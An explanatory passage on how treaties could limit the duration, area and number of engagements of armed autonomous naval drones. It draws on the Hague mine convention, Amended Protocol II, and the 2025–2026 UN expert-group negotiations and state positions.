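Several layers of Australia's system depend on people learning what happened, which is a weakness on a long patrol. An evaluation after a vessel returns can't prevent a second mistake on the same voyage. Australia defends its system as a practical way to apply existing law, while campaigners for a ban want specific limits on autonomous weapons that no commander could relax. Australia could strengthen the system for its fleet, which will include Ghost Shark drone submarines, by evaluating a vessel's reports each time it makes contact and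 requiring a new decision to let the patrol continue.

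## International rules on duration, area and targets

National policies mostly let commanders decide how long a patrol lasts. International law sets firm time limits on some unattended weapons, but those limits cover mines, the oldest weapons that armed forces leave to act alone.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

Sea mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking ships after the fighting ended. China had stayed neutral, but its delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, which regulates automatic contact mines, the kind that explode when a ship touches them. Its rules depend on whether a mine can move:

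- An unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- An anchored mine that stays in place has no fixed time limit. The state that laid it must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make it harmless within a limited time. If the state stops watching the minefield, it must announce the danger zone to shipowners and other governments as soon as military needs allow.

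The one-hour limit for drifting mines starts when control ends, so it restricts how long a mine can be unattended but not how long it can be deployed. In a two-knot current, a mine drifts two nautical miles before it has to be harmless. An anchored mine stays in one place and can be marked on a chart, so a warning is a reasonable substitute for a time limit.

An armed drone vessel is more like a drifting mine. A day after losing contact, a vessel moving at 12 knots could be anywhere within 288 nautical miles of its last known position, an area about twice the size of the Black Sea. A warning that broad would be useless to shipping. If the navy could rely on the vessel to stay inside a box of 40 by 20 nautical miles, a warning would help, though it would also tell the enemy where to look.

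The convention doesn't cover such a vessel, because it regulates only contact mines and torpedoes, which must become harmless once they miss. It also applies only if every state fighting in a war has joined it. Russia had not, so the convention formally bound nobody in the First World War. It also sets no maximum failure rate for the mechanism that disarms a mine.

### The 30-day and 120-day limits of 1996

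States added limits on failure rates in 1996, in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Each CCW protocol covers different weapons, and this one covers land mines and booby traps. Its strictest time limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, because the areas where they land are hard to fence off or map.

Each of these mines must have a self-destruct mechanism and a backup that makes the mine inoperable, usually because a battery runs down. No more than 10% of mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

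Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of them:

| Time after laying | Most mines that may still work |
|---|---|
| Before day 30 | 10,000 |
| After day 30 | 1,000 |
| After day 120 | 10 |

The backup must disable at least 99% of the mines that fail to self-destruct. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct and the backup fails on 1% of those, one mine in 1,000 remains active.

A boat's second engine is less useful if the same fault can stop both engines, but a shared cause of failure can be harmless in a mine. A flat battery that prevents the mine from destroying itself usually prevents the fuze from firing too. A vessel's weapons could fail safely in the same way if the firing circuit needed power to stay enabled.

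The limits greatly reduce the danger, but only after a month. If all 10,000 mines stayed live, they would create 1.2 million mine-days of danger over the first 120 days. The protocol caps that total at 390,000. A farmer who walks into the field on day 5 gets no benefit, since every mine may still be live.

Anti-personnel mines laid by hand may stay active for longer, but only inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. Outside such an area, they must meet the same 30-day and 120-day limits.

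The protocol sets looser rules for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. To the extent feasible, each must stop working once it no longer serves its military purpose. A mine can't detect when that happens, so someone has to guess the time and set a timer before laying it. The underwater vehicle that sank a transport during a ceasefire had the same problem.

Most states later joined the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether. The United States, Russia and China did not join, but all three accepted Amended Protocol II.

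### How much of the mine rule could apply to a vessel

A treaty could put a time limit on a vessel's weapons rather than on the vessel itself. For example, it could require that no more than one weapon lock in 1,000 still allows firing seven days after a person last gave permission. Requiring the vessel to destroy itself after 30 days would be wasteful, because a navy wants its vessel back, and would probably cause pollution.

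A manufacturer could demonstrate that failure rate with 95% confidence by running 2,995 trials without a failure. That many trials are impractical at sea, but the manufacturer could bench-test that many copies of the timer and switch ashore for a week. The test would have to include heat, vibration, salt and restarts, and it would not cover the rest of the vessel.

The 10% allowance makes sense for thousands of cheap mines when a backup disables most of those that fail, but it would not suit a small fleet. In a fleet of 20 vessels with 16 missiles each, 10% would mean that two vessels, with up to 32 missiles between them, could still fire after the deadline.

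A vessel travelling at 12 knots can cover more than 2,000 nautical miles in seven days, so a time limit would need an area limit as well. The area limit would work only if the vessel's position estimate was accurate, so a treaty could also require the weapons to lock when the possible error in that estimate grows too large.

A scattered mine's timer runs only once, but a commander could renew a vessel's seven-day permission every week for a year. Renewal is an advantage if somebody reconsiders the orders each time. But the seven-day limit has little effect if a tired watch team approves each renewal out of habit, so a treaty might also cap the total time before the vessel has to return.

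A mine meets the rule if it expires on time, but this measure of success is the hardest part to apply to autonomous vessels. A vessel with a perfect timer can still sink a ferry on day 2 because its classifier made a mistake. Limiting that risk would require a separate maximum rate for unintended engagements, and sea trials can't demonstrate the very low rates that commanders would want.

### What the UN expert group adopted

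Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the targets, duration and scope of a weapon's operations, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records. The same year, the CCW's members asked the group to draft elements of a possible "instrument", a word that left open whether the result would be binding.

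GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, was more detailed. It would have required states to keep the effects of these weapons predictable and controllable, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Other clauses would have confined each weapon to a defined perimeter and prevented it from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement. States would also have had to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" fit a mechanism to destroy or disable it automatically.

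None of these clauses contained a number, and they used "should" rather than "must". The underwater vehicle in the ceasefire case could have met nearly all of them, because it was limited to a time window, a set area, two classes of target and four torpedoes. Nobody could deactivate it on day 10, but the "and/or" wording would have let the navy rely on an automatic lock instead, even one set for day 27.

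The draft still contained limits on time, space and number of engagements when the Convention on Conventional Weapons expert group on lethal autonomous weapons began its final week. On September 1, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep those limits (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The group adopted a shorter text by consensus on September 4.

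Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the adopted report with a draft from June. It found that the limit on the number of engagements had gone, along with several other safeguards that the December draft also contained:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Number of engagements | States should restrict it | Dropped |
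| Duration and area | States should restrict both | Not among the deletions that Hankyoreh 21 lists |
| Changes to the mission | Significant changes need a human | Dropped |
| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Dropped |
| Review of modified weapons | States should check that they comply with the laws of war | Dropped |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |

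Some wording on duration and area may therefore have survived, but the magazine quotes none. The chair's later summary mentions only measures that specify how people exercise control. Either way, the report sets out elements for future talks, so it does not oblige any navy to shorten a patrol.

Losing the limit on engagements matters a great deal for long missions, because a cap of two attacks between contacts with operators would have limited mistaken attacks even if the software misidentified every ship it met.

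The deleted ban on unpredictable effects was also relevant to duration, because a commander can predict conditions in a strait much better six hours ahead than six weeks ahead. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, and doesn't require anyone to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States called the clause redundant because another paragraph already limited these weapons to lawful uses. Austria replied that the clause restated existing law and that no delegation had objected to it before.

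The June draft had also required weapons to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel said that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham offered definitions, describing traceability as recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them. Investigators of a sinking on day 50 of a patrol would need such a record. The adopted report uses none of the draft's four terms.

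Supporters of the older phrase, including Portugal and Pakistan, feared that the new phrase, "control and human judgment", could include control by a machine because "human" no longer comes before "control". On that reading, a navy could count an onboard safety monitor as the required control while nobody ashore could reach the vessel.

Some late cuts had more practical reasons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September 3 session, shows why the chair removed a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" could have weakened duties that states already have. The chair left the subject for later negotiations.

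### Which vessels the new description covers

The adopted report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components "operating together" that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without intervention by a human operator. The description does not mention duration. According to an understanding that the chair read out before the adoption, recorded in a United Nations transcript, it depends on what a system can do. A vessel with this capability would therefore count as such a system even on days when an operator was approving every shot.

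The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as one formation that a commander has picked out, from a class of targets within which the machine chooses. A vehicle ordered to sink any ship in either of two classes falls within the description, but one ordered to sink a particular convoy may not, even if it has to find that convoy again after a week without contact.

In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari warns that "operating together" is looser than the earlier phrase "functionally integrated". It could cover any sensor able to feed data into an attack. An unarmed scout like Seahawk might then count as part of an autonomous weapon if it passed a ship's position to a missile battery that fired by itself. States that require legal reviews of new weapons might have to review the scout too. The chair said the two phrases mean the same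 thing, but Sari's doubt seems justified because a fleet can connect its sensors and weapons differently from one day to the next.

### The outcome in November 2026

The expert group sent its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the talks ended in the early hours of November 21. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the 128 member states mandated the experts to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028. The states postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished.

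Support for binding rules has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. This count is broader because it is not limited to negotiating on the basis of the draft, so comparing it with the earlier figures somewhat overstates the growth. The CCW works by consensus, however, and opposition from the United States, Russia and others was enough to prevent a treaty mandate.

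Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The new mandate goes beyond the previous one because the experts now have to write an instrument, not only its elements. But the instrument may take effect too late to shape the first fleets. The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability in October 2027, more than a year before the mandate runs out. Amended Protocol II entered into force 31 months after its adoption. At the same pace, a protocol adopted in December 2028 would take effect in July 2031, and only for the states that accepted it.

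Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. They would probably get stronger limits sooner, but the states with the largest programs might stay out, as the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine ban.

### Why states disagree about new limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that goes beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the wording Amended Protocol II uses to define anti-personnel mines. The organization finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these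 weapons.

For a vessel that hunts ships, the ban would matter mainly for guns that fire at boarders. The paper also asks states to restore a clause that restricts autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This clause would affect more of the vessel's work, and the case for it is stronger on longer patrols, because targets that are not military by nature have more time to lose their military role. The paper supports the draft's limits on duration and area but does not suggest a number of days.

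Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that sought a binding protocol in November. They argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria also wants to avoid conflicting national interpretations, and says more discussion without a mandate to negotiate won't settle the remaining disputes.

In *Target profiles* (2020), the British campaign group Article 36 makes the most direct argument for limits on time and place. It says that states need to control when, where and for how long a weapon operates so that the wider rules can work. A commander can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only in circumstances they know something about, and a limit on duration gives those circumstances less time to change after the decision.

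The United States prefers voluntary norms. In March 2026 ThePrint carried a Reuters report that the United States, Russia and others considered existing law sufficient. A good argument for this view is that no single time limit would suit every location. Seven days may be far too long beside a ferry route and needlessly short in an empty part of the ocean, while the duty to take precautions adjusts to both.

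Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate said there was no convincing case for new restrictions and that these weapons could reduce harm in war, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. One navy could then require a human decision before every attack while another counted a month-old order as human control.

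Turkey addressed duration more directly. On September 4 it said that "control and human judgment" should not require "constant direct human control" over every phase of a weapon's use, and that a system may act autonomously within limits a person authorized earlier, including to navigate and protect itself. Turkey does not want the group's work to lead to a binding treaty. Its reading of human control is sensible for navigation, because a submerged vehicle could not operate under constant direct control. But Turkey did not say how old the authorization for an attack may be, which is the most important detail.

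China supports a ban in principle but describes the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2018 position paper it listed five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control during the whole task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it starts.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and can exceed human expectations.

A vehicle that contacts its commander every 12 days would probably escape this description, because someone can terminate it at the next contact. Freezing its models before departure would also prevent it from learning. If the ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics, few navies would want to build a weapon it covers. "Impossibility of termination" would be more useful as a test if it meant that nobody could stop the weapon within a stated number of hours. In September 2026 China welcomed the experts'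 report and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

The argument that existing law is enough is weaker for duration than it seems. Indiscriminate use of land mines was already unlawful before 1996, yet the United States, Russia and China all accepted the 30-day and 120-day limits. Engineers can design to a numerical limit, and testers can check whether a system meets it. Critics fairly object that no single limit suits every sea, but a treaty could require each state to declare a limit for each type of weapon and area, subject to a common maximum.

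### How other states could check a time limit

Members of Amended Protocol II report to each other every year and consult when they have doubts, but the protocol has no inspectors. ICRAC (2018), a group of experts who campaign for robot arms control, described stronger options for autonomous weapons. A treaty organization could place tags and tamper-proof monitors on declared systems, inspect them on site and carry out forensic analysis.

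How well these methods work depends on which length of time the treaty limits. For a large surface vessel, deployment length is the easiest to check, because satellites and observers near the port can see the vessel leave and return. An underwater drone launched from a larger ship at night is much harder to track.

The contact interval is nearly impossible to check from outside. A vessel can receive orders by listening to a broadcast without sending any signal, so 12 days of radio silence don't prove that it received none. Even if it sends an encrypted transmission every day, observers can't tell whether anybody reads the reports. The time between activating a weapon and using it is even harder to observe, since activation may depend on a single switch inside the hull. Foreign observers can most easily measure the length of the deployment, which matters least to the decision to use force.

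Inspectors could examine the weapon lock while the vessel is in port and seal its casing. Suppose a navy has 20 vessels and has secretly bypassed the locks on two. If inspectors choose five vessels at random and always recognize a bypass, they have a 45% chance of finding at least one. With ten vessels the chance is 76%, and to exceed 95% they need to inspect 16. Few navies would open that many vessels to a rival. Inspecting a software lock also provides little assurance, because an update could remove the lock the next day.

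A time limit would be easier to trust if it depended on hardware that wears out. The firing circuit could run only on a sealed battery that nobody can recharge at sea, much like the backup in a scattered mine. A circuit that draws two watts uses 1,440 watt-hours in 30 days. Inspectors could measure the draw and the battery's capacity without learning how the vessel recognizes targets. The battery would limit the whole patrol, but not the age of each order, and a navy could cheat by redesigning the circuit to draw one watt, which would double the time.

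States could use records to check the age of orders. Each time a commander renewed permission to fire, the navy would send the treaty organization a digital fingerprint of the order, which would not reveal the order's contents. After a disputed sinking, the navy would hand over the original order, and investigators could check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. They would also need the vessel's own logs, because the fingerprint can't establish whether the vessel followed the order.

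Limits on the number of engagements would be easier to verify than limits on duration, area or targets. American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear missiles and warheads for decades, and counting the missile cells on an uncrewed ship is no harder. A ship could exceed its limit by reloading at sea, but that usually takes time and another ship, which gives observers a chance to notice. The experts' December draft included such a limit but the adopted report does not, so supporters would have to restore it during the 2027 and 2028 talks.

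Most inspections would stop once a war began, just when navies had the strongest reasons to keep armed vessels out longer. A sealed battery or a small magazine would still limit a vessel then, at least until its next refit in port.
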